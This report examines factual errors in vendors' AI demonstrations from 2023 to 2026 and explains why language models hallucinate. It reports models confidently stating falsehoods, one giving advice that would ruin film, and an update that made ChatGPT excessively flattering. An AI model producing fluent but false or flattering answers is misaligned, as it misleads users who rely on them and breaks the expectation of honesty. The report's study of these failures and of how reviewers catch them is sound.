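# Why errors slip through vendors' own curated AI demonstrations

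## What is a curated AI demonstration, and who checks it before release?

In February 2023, Google released a promotional video for its new chatbot, Bard, in which Bard falsely stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. According to *A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), a ground-based telescope in Chile captured the first such image in 2004, before Webb's launch in 2021.

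The Bard video is a curated demonstration, which is an AI output or result that a vendor (the company that makes or sells the product) selected and could inspect before showing it to the public. Vendors use such demonstrations at launches, in advertisements and in blog posts. Unlike ordinary users, they pick the question, can run it many times and keep the best answer, and employ people who can check the facts before anyone outside the company sees the result. An error that remains may come from the model, as Bard's did, or from the staff who prepare the accompanying material, who might mislabel a chart, for example.

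### Four forms of demonstration

Demonstrations differ in how much chance they give anyone to inspect the output beforehand.

An edited video or advertisement gives the vendor the most opportunity to check the output before release, because the output is recorded, editors go through it repeatedly, and the vendor can delay release until someone has checked every sentence. Bard's telescope answer appeared in this form.

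A recording shown at a live event leaves less time for checking, though still some. According to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (2023), when Microsoft presented its AI-assisted Bing search in February 2023, the executive on stage, Yusuf Mehdi, told the audience that the searches were real but had been recorded the day before. Microsoft therefore had about a day to read the answers. An independent researcher later found several errors in them.

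Staff usually make slides and charts of results from test scores. Checking one means comparing each bar with the number it represents, which takes minutes if the data are at hand. Even so, OpenAI showed mislabeled bar graphs in its GPT-5 launch livestream, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

In an unscripted live run, the vendor chooses the task and may rehearse it, but the AI generates the answer in front of the audience. Strictly speaking, such an answer is not a curated demonstration, because nobody could inspect it first.

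### Why a crash on stage is not a review failure

At Google's phone launch in August 2024, David Citron, a product director, told the audience that "all the demos today are live." He then photographed a concert poster and asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, whether his calendar was free on the night of the show. NBC Bay Area (2024) reported that the assistant froze and displayed an error message, did the same on a second attempt, and worked on the third after Citron switched phones.

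This was awkward for Google, but no reviewer had overlooked anything. A review failure happens when someone examines an output and decides to let it through, and on that stage there was no output to examine. Everyone present could also see the fault, because Gemini showed an error message instead of an answer. Bard's software, by contrast, ran smoothly but gave wrong content. If Gemini had confidently stated a false concert date, that would have been a factual error, but still not one that a reviewer had passed.

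Rehearsal can catch some live faults, but it missed two at Meta's Connect event in September 2025. A cook on stage asked a pair of Meta's smart glasses for help with a sauce, and the assistant skipped ahead several steps and kept glitching. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reports that, according to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, the spoken command started the assistant on every pair of Meta glasses in the building and overloaded the single development server to which Meta had routed the traffic. "That obviously didn't happen in rehearsal," Bosworth said, in remarks that Futurism also reported, because fewer people had been wearing the glasses. The second fault, which stopped Mark Zuckerberg from answering a video call, came from a bug that Meta had never seen before. Bosworth called both of them demo failures rather than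 product failures.

Another such stumble came at OpenAI's DevDay event in September 2026, when a presenter asked one of the company's new Dots agents for an update on user testing. The agent acknowledged the request, stayed silent for about ten seconds and then replied that it was still checking (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’*, 2026). These episodes are evidence about reliability and how well a rehearsal matches the real event, but they reveal very little about how well people read AI output for errors.

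### Why a staged video raises a different problem

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the system appeared to watch a person's hands and drawings and comment aloud in real time. It had done neither; Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Google acknowledged this to Bloomberg, and *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) also describes it.

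Google published a description of the method, *How it's Made*, on the same day. In it, Chen (2023), a creative director at the company, sets out prompts behind the video. When shown only a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named rock, paper, scissors after Chen supplied all three hand positions together and added "Hint: it's a game." For a trick with a ball under shuffled cups, Chen first taught the model a notation for the ball's position and gave it two worked examples. Gemini then tracked the next swap correctly, but Chen notes that it "won't always get this challenge right."

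People who watched only the video learned much less. The advertising lawyers at Kelley Drye point out that the on-screen notice read only "Sequences shortened throughout." Viewers had to click "more" in the description below the video to read the fuller statement that Google had reduced the waiting time and shortened the answers.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real," and Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, wrote that its prompts and outputs were real and that it illustrated what products built on Gemini "could" look like. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) cites reports of criticism inside Google, including one employee's view that the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easily Gemini produced impressive results. The defense does not fully address critics' objection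 that the video made Gemini appear to see and speak live, since a video with real outputs can still give that impression.

This distinction matters for the study of missed errors. A fact-checker could have confirmed every answer in the Gemini video, even though viewers came away with a false belief about what the product could do. The people who made the video knew how they had made it, so this was a decision about presentation and not an oversight.

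The National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog within the US nonprofit BBB National Programs, asked whether Google's video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts and how quickly it answered, according to Advanced Television's *Google unlists Gemini capabilities video*. Google agreed to unlist the video, which stayed viewable beside the explanatory blog post. The division treated the claims as discontinued and did not rule on their merits.

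Google's two episodes also show a trade-off for vendors. They can vet an edited video as much as they like, but it is weaker evidence that the product works than a live run, whose answers nobody can vet in advance.

### From prompt to publication

The order of work below is reconstructed from what Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed about specific demonstrations. Individual productions will differ, and the approval stage is inferred from how large companies usually work.

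1. **Choosing the task and prompt.** Staff look for a question that shows the product well and then adjust the wording, as Chen did with hints and examples. Someone who knows the subject can prevent trouble here by writing down the correct answer before running the model.
2. **Running the model and keeping an output.** The same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The person at the keyboard sees the failures as well as the successes, is the first to read the chosen answer, and can look it up straight away.
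3. **Editing.** Editors cut waiting time, shorten answers and add voices or captions. They can create an error by removing a qualification, and a comparison of the edited text with the full output would reveal it.
4. **Preparing the surrounding material.** Writers and designers produce the script, the blog post and any charts. The analyst who ran the tests is the natural person to compare a chart with its data.
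5. **Approval.** Product managers, communications staff, lawyers and executives may all look at the finished piece. A lawyer is more likely to query a claim about the product than one about astronomy, so a factual error can pass several people at this stage unless one of them has the job of checking facts.
6. **Rehearsal or preview.** Presenters run through the event, and the vendor may show the product to invited outsiders. A rehearsal brings out crashes and timing problems. It brings out false statements only if somebody attends to what the answers say.
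7. **Publication.** Journalists, specialists and competitors see the demonstration for the first time. Outsiders caught the Bard and Bing errors here.

More people see the material at each step, but fewer of them know how the output was produced or which parts nobody has checked.

### What vendors have disclosed about their checks

The vendors' public responses to these cases contain few details of internal review. Bove reported that after the Bard error, a Google spokesperson said it underlined "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting one that week, called Trusted Tester. The video had come out the same week, and the remark does not establish whether anyone had checked it. Microsoft responded to the Bing findings by saying that it expected mistakes during a preview period and that feedback would help the models improve. It did not say who, if anyone,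 had checked the recorded answers during the day before the event.

Willison (2025), a software developer, describes visiting OpenAI's headquarters with four other developers a couple of weeks before the GPT-5 launch. They signed confidentiality agreements and spent a couple of hours experimenting with the new models while a professional crew filmed them. Their task was to try the models, which is different from proofreading launch slides.

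Another disclosure concerns a model release rather than a demonstration. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and published an account of what went wrong. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI explains that its automated evaluations "generally looked good" and a small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released the update anyway. Checks before release can fail because testers miss a problem or, as in this case, because the company goes ahead despite their concerns.

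None of these statements includes how many people read each output, how long they had, or whether anyone compared it with a source. It is therefore unclear whether anyone checked the telescope sentence.

### How a language model produces a fluent falsehood

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. To answer a question, the program computes how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chen also describes Gemini as "predicting what might come next."

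That loop has no step for checking a reference work. Developers can attach a search engine, as Microsoft did with Bing, but the model still writes its summary by prediction, and the summary may not match the pages it cites. Sentences of the form "this telescope took the first picture of that object" are common in writing about astronomy, and naming the wrong telescope leaves the grammar, tone and vocabulary just as good. The resulting sentence is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It is also fluent output, meaning text, speech or graphics that are well formed and easy to take in, whether or not they are correct.

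Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such errors arise from ordinary statistics, because training leads a model to produce some incorrect statements when it cannot distinguish them from facts. They add that the usual tests then encourage models to keep guessing. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30 percent chance of being right expects 0.3 points from a guess and zero from admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would be worth 0.3 minus 0.7, or −0.4, and abstaining would be better. They therefore want the makers of established benchmarks to change their scoring.

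Later training can have the same effect. Many developers refine their models using people's ratings of sample answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible but made-up answer can therefore earn more reward than one that admits doubt.

Researchers disagree about how far developers can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof does not show how often models hallucinate on the everyday questions that vendors put in advertisements. On the other side, the review cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

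### Measuring what a reviewer catches

A miss is an error in output that the reviewer passed. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer marks as wrong.

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 statements, of which 10 are false, and marks 12 as wrong. Only six of those 12 are false, so the detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The other six are false alarms, about 3 percent of the 190 true statements. Of the 188 statements the reviewer passed, 184 are true, so almost 98 percent of the approved material is accurate even though the reviewer missed four of the ten errors.

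Neither measure is enough alone. A reviewer who marks all 200 statements as wrong has a perfect detection rate but raises 190 false alarms. A reviewer who passes them all raises no false alarms and is right about 95 percent of the statements, but catches no errors. Errors in statements that nobody reads count here as unchecked rather than missed.

The same measures apply to scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to keep human supervision of AI reliable as its work becomes too large or too hard for people to check directly. One method uses a second model to criticize the first model's answer, which gives the human judge possible errors to check. Another divides a long task into pieces short enough for a person to examine. Curated demonstrations are among the easier cases to check because the outputs are short, many of the facts are public, and the vendor decides when to publish.

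## Which demonstrations contained errors, and what exactly was wrong?

The record runs from February 2023 to September 2026 and covers nine demonstrations by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the startup Humane. Eight of them contained a clear mistake. Experts disagree about whether the ninth, a set of test scores that OpenAI kept revising, contained any.

### Google Bard on the James Webb telescope, February 2023

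Google introduced Bard in a blog post on February 6, 2023. The post included a GIF of the chatbot answering a question, which Google also posted on Twitter, according to Gizmodo. The user in the GIF asked which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old. One of Bard's three answers falsely claimed that Webb had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

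Grant Tremblay, an astrophysicist, corrected the claim on Twitter the next day. His post, reproduced by Android Authority, credited the 2004 image from Chile to Chauvin and colleagues, who had used the Very Large Telescope and adaptive optics, which corrects for atmospheric blurring. Astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet. Bruce Macintosh, director of the University of California Observatories, also objected, saying he had photographed a planet outside our solar system 14 years before Webb's launch. A Verge article archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes both scientists. PCMag reported that Macintosh also suggested "ambiguous" NASA press releases might have contributed to the mistake.

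The wider public learned of the error on February 8, when Reuters reported it in *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023), shortly before Google was due to present more of Bard at an event in Paris. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9 percent during the day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before and its shares rose, so the telescope error may not account for the whole fall.

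Google did not dispute the error. It announced the Trusted Tester program and told PCMag that it would combine outside feedback with its own internal testing.

Some of the coverage added another mistake. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had called Webb the first telescope to *discover* a planet outside the solar system. Bard's sentence was about taking pictures, and astronomers can detect a planet without photographing it.

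### Microsoft Bing on Gap, a vacuum cleaner and Mexico City, February 2023

Microsoft presented its new Bing on February 7, 2023, using Yusuf Mehdi's searches, which had been recorded the day before. Reporters at first paid much more attention to Bard's mistake. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher of search engines and AI, then checked Mehdi's demonstration answer by answer. He published his findings in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog, and news sites picked them up on February 14. Other researchers also found errors. According to OnMSFT, one of them accused Brereton of plagiarism, and he replied that several people had had the same idea.

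Brereton found problems in all the answers except the three about Mexican painters, a Super Bowl party and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda.

Mehdi asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from the clothing company Gap's report on the third quarter of 2022. The answer included gross margin, which is the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods, and operating margin, which is the share left after running costs as well. It also included diluted earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, counting those the company may still have to issue. Companies often give such figures both as they stand and "adjusted" to leave out unusual items, which in Gap's case included write-downs connected with its Yeezy Gap clothing line.

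| Item | Shown by Bing | In Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | Same |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Same |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is unadjusted) |
| Merchandise margin, adjusted | Down 3.7 percentage points | Down 4.8 percentage points |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Diluted earnings per share, adjusted | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
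| Sales outlook | Growth in the low double digits | Decline in the mid-single digits |
| Outlook for operating margin and earnings per share | About 7%; $1.60 to $1.75 | Brereton found neither |

Brereton wrote that Bing had managed to "make all the numbers wrong," but this is an overstatement, because the first two lines are correct. He thought Bing had copied them directly from the report. The 37.4 percent figure also comes from the report, but Bing mislabeled it. The 5.9 percent and $0.42 figures do not appear there. The most serious error is in the sales outlook, because Bing reported growth where the company had forecast a decline, which would have misled any investor who relied on it.

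Mehdi then had Bing compare Gap with Lululemon. Bing gave Lululemon a gross margin of 58.7 percent, when the company had reported 55.9 percent, and earnings of $1.65 per share, when the correct figure was $2.00. It also gave an operating margin of 20.7 percent; Brereton put the true figure at 19 percent, and Gordon gives the adjusted figure as 19.4 percent. Bing had Lululemon's cash and inventory right but Gap's wrong; Gap had $679 million in cash and $3.04 billion in inventory. Bing correctly showed Lululemon's margins as far higher than Gap's, so someone who read the table only for its general message would have had little reason to check any one cell.

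When asked for the pros and cons of the three best-selling pet vacuums, Bing said a Bissell handheld model was noisy, had weak suction and was limited by a 16-foot cord. Brereton found that the HGTV article Bing cited didn't mention noise or suction, and that the product it recommended was cordless. Readers then pointed out that Bissell also sells a corded vacuum under the same name. Brereton added a note to his post conceding that the corded model might be noisy, and concluded that Bing had probably described one product while citing another. That is a less serious error than inventing the drawbacks, as he had first alleged, but it would still have misled a shopper who followed the link.

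**Mexico City bars.** After Bing planned a five-day trip to Mexico City, Mehdi asked it where to find nightlife. Bing said two of the bars it suggested, El Almacen and El Marra, had no ratings or reviews yet, but El Almacen had about 500 reviews on Google and Brereton found many ratings of El Marra. Bing also left out that El Almacen is one of the city's oldest gay bars. It told users they could see the menu and make reservations on the website for Cecconi's Bar, but Brereton found no such site. Bing described Primer Nivel Night Club as popular with a young crowd, but he found one TripAdvisor review from 2014 and nothing on Facebook after 2016. He accepted Bing's description of a fifth venue, Guadalajara de Noche.

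These findings are less certain than those about Gap because Brereton worked from web pages and photographs, and some of his objections, such as the one about whether a bar looks "cozy," are matters of taste. The missing reviews are the easiest to verify.

According to Gordon, CNN separately found that Bing credited some statements to sources that did not contain them. Microsoft told OnMSFT that it was aware of the reports and had "analyzed their findings" to improve the product. It added that thousands of people had used the new Bing in the previous week and found value in it. The company did not contest any of the corrections, and in its statement it did not mention any change to the recorded presentation.

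### Humane's AI Pin on an eclipse and almonds, November 2023

Humane launched the AI Pin, a small voice assistant that clips to clothing, with a ten-minute recorded video in which the device gave two wrong answers. About a week later, Sam Sheffer acknowledged both errors on Humane's behalf on the company's Discord server. Khan reproduces the statement in *Humane says two pre-recorded AI Pin demos had incorrect results*.

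The first question was about where to watch an upcoming solar eclipse. The Pin gave a viewing location for an earlier eclipse, an error Sheffer attributed to a bug in pre-release software. The second was about almonds that Humane co-founder Imran Chaudhri was holding. The Pin gave the protein content of half a cup of almonds instead of the protein in the almonds in his hand.

Humane promised to replace the video on its website and said it had already fixed the faults. Sheffer's account of the almond answer is hard to follow. He described two ways of answering and called "the former," which was the half-cup figure, the "correct and current behaviour." If he meant what he wrote, the device was working as designed, but the design did not fit the question. Khan said basic fact-checking might have prevented both errors.

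### Google's film-camera advice, May 2024

At its annual developer conference, Google I/O, Google played a video in which a photographer points a phone at a film camera and asks, "Why is the lever not moving all the way?" The lever advances the film after each shot. Gemini listed suggestions, and the video highlighted one: "open the back door and gently remove the film."

Opening the camera in daylight ruins the pictures, because film stays sensitive to light until it is developed. PetaPixel's *Google’s New Gemini AI Confidently Gives Wrong Camera Advice* adds that the photographer in the video was clearly outdoors or in a lit room. A stuck lever most likely means that the roll is finished, and the fix is to wind the film back into its light-proof canister before opening the camera. Gemini's list did include pressing the rewind button, which is harmless, but the highlighting made matters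 worse by drawing attention to the destructive step instead.

The Verge noticed the mistake first, and PetaPixel reported it the same week as the event, without a reply from Google. PetaPixel called the mistake "a completely unforced error," because someone had to record the answer, edit it into a video and decide that it showed the product well.

A photographer might well open the back of a jammed camera in a darkroom. Gemini's answer didn't mention the need for a darkroom, and opening the back in the light would ruin the photos the user was trying to save.

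### OpenAI's SearchGPT on festival dates, July 2024

OpenAI announced SearchGPT, a prototype search tool, with a recorded video in which a user looks for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. Within days, Matteo Wong of The Atlantic checked the first result with the festival's box office. SearchGPT had listed the festival as running into August, but its last concert was in July. The dates on the screen were those on which the box office would be closed. The tool had evidently taken real dates from a web page and attached them to the wrong event, much as Bing had done with Gap's gross margin. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and described SearchGPT as an early prototype that it would keep improving.

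### Google's Gouda advertisement, February 2025

For the 2025 Super Bowl, Google made 50 ads, one for each US state, about small businesses that use Gemini in its Workspace office software. In the Wisconsin ad, the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart asks Gemini for a description of Gouda. The text on his screen describes Gouda as "accounting for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption."

Nate Hake, a travel blogger, called this "unequivocally false" on X. There are no reliable worldwide figures to check it against, but the experts whom reporters consulted agreed with him. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, thought Gouda was probably the most common variety in international trade but almost certainly not the most eaten. He guessed that people eat more Indian paneer, or more of the fresh cheeses of South America and the Near East, than any other cheese.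 Gouda is not among the ten most popular cheeses in the United States, according to government data cited by Ivanova (2025) in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google’s Gemini AI contained a whopper*.

Google at first defended the text. Jerry Dischler, the president of its cloud applications business, told Hake that it was "not a hallucination" and that several websites carried the same statistic. Thurrott reproduces a post Dischler wrote about it on February 1, eight days before the game. By the morning of the game, Google had removed the number from the advertisement, which now called Gouda "one of the most popular cheeses in the world," and the shop had made the same change on its website.

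The two accounts of that change are mostly consistent. The owner told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that he asked Google to alter the advertisement after hearing about the mistake. A Google spokesperson told Ivanova that the company asked the owner how he would handle it, and that he suggested having Gemini rewrite the description without the statistic.

It is much less clear who first wrote the sentence. The Verge found old copies of the shop's website with the same description, and Thurrott dates one of them to August 2020, more than two years before Google released any chatbot to the public. Futurism considered whether Google had faked the scene or had prompted its AI to reproduce the existing page word for word. Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad* concludes that Google faked the scene and that the mistake was probably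 human. Google maintained that the AI had drawn on a website that was wrong.

The archived page shows that the claim did not originate with Gemini, but it doesn't show whether Gemini repeated the text while Google was filming or someone pasted it in. Either way, Google presented an old description as newly generated text without correcting the false number in it.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 charts, August 2025

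In OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream, the bars on some charts of test results did not match the numbers printed on them. FlowingData, a site about data visualization, lists the mismatches and when they appeared.

About five minutes into the stream, a chart showed a bar labeled 69.1 percent at the same height as one labeled 30.8 percent, although the first should have been more than twice as tall. A bar labeled 52.8 on the same chart was taller than the one labeled 69.1. Half an hour in, a chart about deception by AI models showed a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4. Viewers could spot these errors by comparing the labels with the bars, without knowing anything about the tests.

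Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the chart errors a "mega chart screwup" on X, and the company's own account apologized for an "unintentional chart crime." On Reddit, Altman said that some slides had the right numbers but bars that staff had drawn wrongly overnight, while another slide had the wrong numbers. He blamed human error by exhausted staff who had worked late, and added that much of a livestream comes together only in the final hours. OpenAI's blog post about the launch had the correct charts.

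Tech.co points out that the public has only Altman's word that no AI drew the charts, and that an AI company would hardly want to blame the model it was launching. FlowingData remarked that OpenAI had not said whether it used ChatGPT to make them. Altman's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Tech.co also judged that the errors made GPT-5 look better than it was.

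### Microsoft's Copilot text-size advertisement, November 2025

On November 12, 2025, the official Windows account on X posted a 42-second advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In it, the YouTuber UrAvgConsumer asks Copilot for help making the text on a Windows 11 screen bigger.

1. The presenter opens the Settings app and asks Copilot where to click. Copilot highlights the Display settings.
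2. The presenter asks where to click next, and Copilot highlights Scale, which enlarges everything on the screen, including the text.
3. The presenter asks which percentage to choose. Copilot recommends 150 percent, the value already selected.
4. The presenter chooses 200 percent without remarking on the advice.

The third step is clearly wrong, because following the recommendation would have changed nothing. The second is more debatable. Raising the scale does make text larger, but Windows has a separate Accessibility setting that changes only the text, which is what the presenter had asked for. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* criticizes Copilot for both steps.

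Viewers pointed out the problem in replies, and one asked how much Microsoft had paid the presenter not to notice that the value was already selected. X users later added directions to the Accessibility setting in a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. Microsoft deleted the advertisement about a week after posting it, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes in the demo*. Windows Central had found no official statement from Microsoft when it covered the story.

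Windows Latest also repeated the task and found that the spoken phrase in the advertisement does not by itself turn on Copilot Vision, the feature that lets the assistant highlight things on the screen. In that test, Copilot had trouble at first and then gave the right directions. The product could evidently do better than it did in the advertisement, and Microsoft could have filmed another take.

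### OpenAI's changing scores for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, in a blog post with long tables of scores on standard benchmarks. Several of those scores changed over the next two days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes by comparing an internet archive's saved copies of the page.

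The score that changed most visibly was the hallucination rate on one of OpenAI's internal tests, where lower is better. Astra replaced the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Times are in US Eastern.

| Version of the post | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. (five archived copies) | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 5 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

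The middle pair of figures was on the page when most readers first managed to open it. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., taken it down and put it back up. It gave Forlini three successive explanations for the removal: a software bug, an internet outage, and finally a reason it said it could not disclose but that was unrelated to the scores.

Other scores changed too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, dropped from 87.8 percent to 78. Astra's score stayed at 97.6, so its lead doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6. Forlini found the Anthropic score at 83 percent on September 4, and it was 87.8 again in the September 5 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some changes were unfavorable to Astra, such as when OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional,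 a medical test, by between one and two points.

OpenAI also changed Sol's score on a test of whether a model can turn recently discovered software flaws into working attacks, raising it from 5.5 to 11.5 percent and later restoring 5.5. It told Forlini that it was considering the reversal because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. But in a footnote to the September 5 version, OpenAI calls the 5.5 percent "an artifact" of a limit on the number of steps in the test, which customers using the maximum setting would not face. It is hard to say which score is right, because the first explanation implies that 11.5 percent was misleading, while the second casts doubt on 5.5 percent.

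OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had "made fixes" so that the published numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

It is disputed whether any of these were errors. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing," or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation barely described the hallucination test and didn't even give the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the model version, settings and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever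 they revise a score.

OpenAI's return to 4.2 percent suggests that it no longer stood by the 2 percent figure. OpenAI also writes in the post that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. If this refers to the same test, it fits 4.2 against 12.2 (a ratio of 2.9) much better than 2 against 9.4 (a ratio of 4.7). But OpenAI's comments to Forlini do not explain where the 2 percent came from. It could have been a typing mistake, a valid result from a different setup or a favorable run that someone later decided not to use.

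The best-known number in the post is Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, which OpenAI reported next to 7.8 percent for Sol. Both scores are genuine, so the fault, if there was one, was in putting them side by side. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, confirmed the 99.9 percent, but only with OpenAI software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the foundation's standard software, which was also used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore treats 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair comparison, and concedes that TNW's own launch coverage had printed 99.9 against 7.8 without a caveat. OpenAI had mentioned its different software in a footnote.

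### The errors by type

"Model" in this table includes the software that a vendor builds around a model, such as a search tool.

| Type | Demonstration | What was wrong | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Bard, 2023 | First picture of a planet outside the solar system | Model |
| Wrong fact | Bing, 2023 | Mexico City bars: reviews, website | Model |
| Wrong fact | AI Pin, 2023 | Location of an earlier eclipse; protein for the wrong amount of almonds | Model |
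| Wrong fact | Gouda advertisement, 2025 | Share of world cheese consumption | Disputed: text older than Gemini |
| Misread document | Bing, 2023 | Gap and Lululemon accounts; corded and cordless vacuums confused | Model |
| Misread document | SearchGPT, 2024 | Box-office closure given as festival dates | Model |
| Unsafe advice | Film camera, 2024 | Opening the camera in the light | Model |
| Useless advice | Copilot, 2025 | Recommending the setting already in use | Model |
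| Wrong chart | GPT-5, 2025 | Bars that did not match their labels; wrong numbers on one slide | Staff, according to Altman |
| Disputed figures | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Scores revised and partly restored | Staff, if they were errors |

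## What can a handful of known cases tell us?

Eight demonstrations with clear mistakes show that wrong answers can reach the public in material that a vendor had every chance to inspect, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require the total number of demonstrations that vendors released between February 2023 and September 2026, which nobody has published. Eight would be 8 percent of 100 demonstrations but only 0.08 percent of 10,000. The count of eight is also uncertain, because it leaves out any error that outsiders never noticed.

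The known cases are also an unusual selection. They come from four companies whose launches reporters were following closely, and most involve errors that an outsider could confirm with a public document, a web search or a careful look at the screen. Successful demonstrations leave almost no record because correct answers are not news.

### The search for an audit

No systematic audit of the answers shown in vendors' demonstrations appears to exist. In the closest study, *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) divided 53 promotional videos for generative AI products, released between August 2022 and July 2024, into 248 segments and looked for techniques of exaggeration. In 50 of the videos, they found at least one way of making AI seem mysterious, such as showing an impressive result without the prompt behind it. They do not report how many of the outputs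 on screen were correct. They also chose videos partly by view count, so an error rate from their sample would describe popular videos rather than all promotional videos.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has looked at far more advertisements, but it was studying how advertisers use the term "AI," not whether their claims were true. The ASA scans more than 3 million ads a month with its own software. Its *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024) identified about 16,000 different AI-related ads in three months. Some 68 percent were for business products such as accounting software, which few journalists are likely to check. The total can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI demonstrations, because many of the ads show no AI output. In ads for established products such as laptops and televisions, about 70 percent of the claims were general phrases like "AI phone."

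In the United States, the National Advertising Division starts about a fifth of its cases itself, and BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists four such cases under artificial intelligence. The division picks cases for reasons such as an ad targeting vulnerable people or raising a new issue, so its findings do not represent AI advertising as a whole. According to the law firm Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims*, only one of the division's 2025 decisions directly examined how reliable the advertised AI was. That case concerned a baby monitor that, in its maker's own tests, detected laughter with about 89 percent accuracy and crying with 78 percent.

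Other inquiries dealt with how a product was described, not whether an answer on screen was accurate. Samsung, for example, agreed to stop claiming that its refrigerator "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge." Jacobs reports in *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* that the camera could identify only 33 foods.

An audit of demonstrations would be feasible, since researchers have already done something similar for everyday AI output. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) breaks the AI-written summaries in Google's search results into separate claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with the pages that the summary cites. The model labels each claim as clearly supported, supported only in vaguer terms, subject to conflicting sources, contradicted or not mentioned. Someone could do the same for vendors' advertisements,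 provided they drew up the list before knowing which ones contained errors. They would also need to look beyond the cited pages, because this method tests agreement with a source and would pass the Gouda statistic if the source contained the same false number.

### How many errors would survive a good review?

Without a real count, an invented example can give some idea of what to expect. Suppose a vendor makes 50 advertisements with four factual claims in each, or 200 claims in all. If 3 percent of the claims are wrong at first, there are six errors. If reviewers catch 80 percent of them, an average of 1.2 errors remain across all 50 published advertisements.

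The same numbers give the chance that at least one error gets through. Any given claim has a 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 probability of being both wrong and missed. If the claims are independent, the probability that none of the 200 claims is a missed error is (1 − 0.006)^200, or about 0.30. The vendor therefore has roughly a 70 percent chance of publishing at least one error, even though its reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. With reviewers who catch 95 percent, the expected number of surviving errors drops to 0.3 and the chance of at least one drops to about 26 percent.

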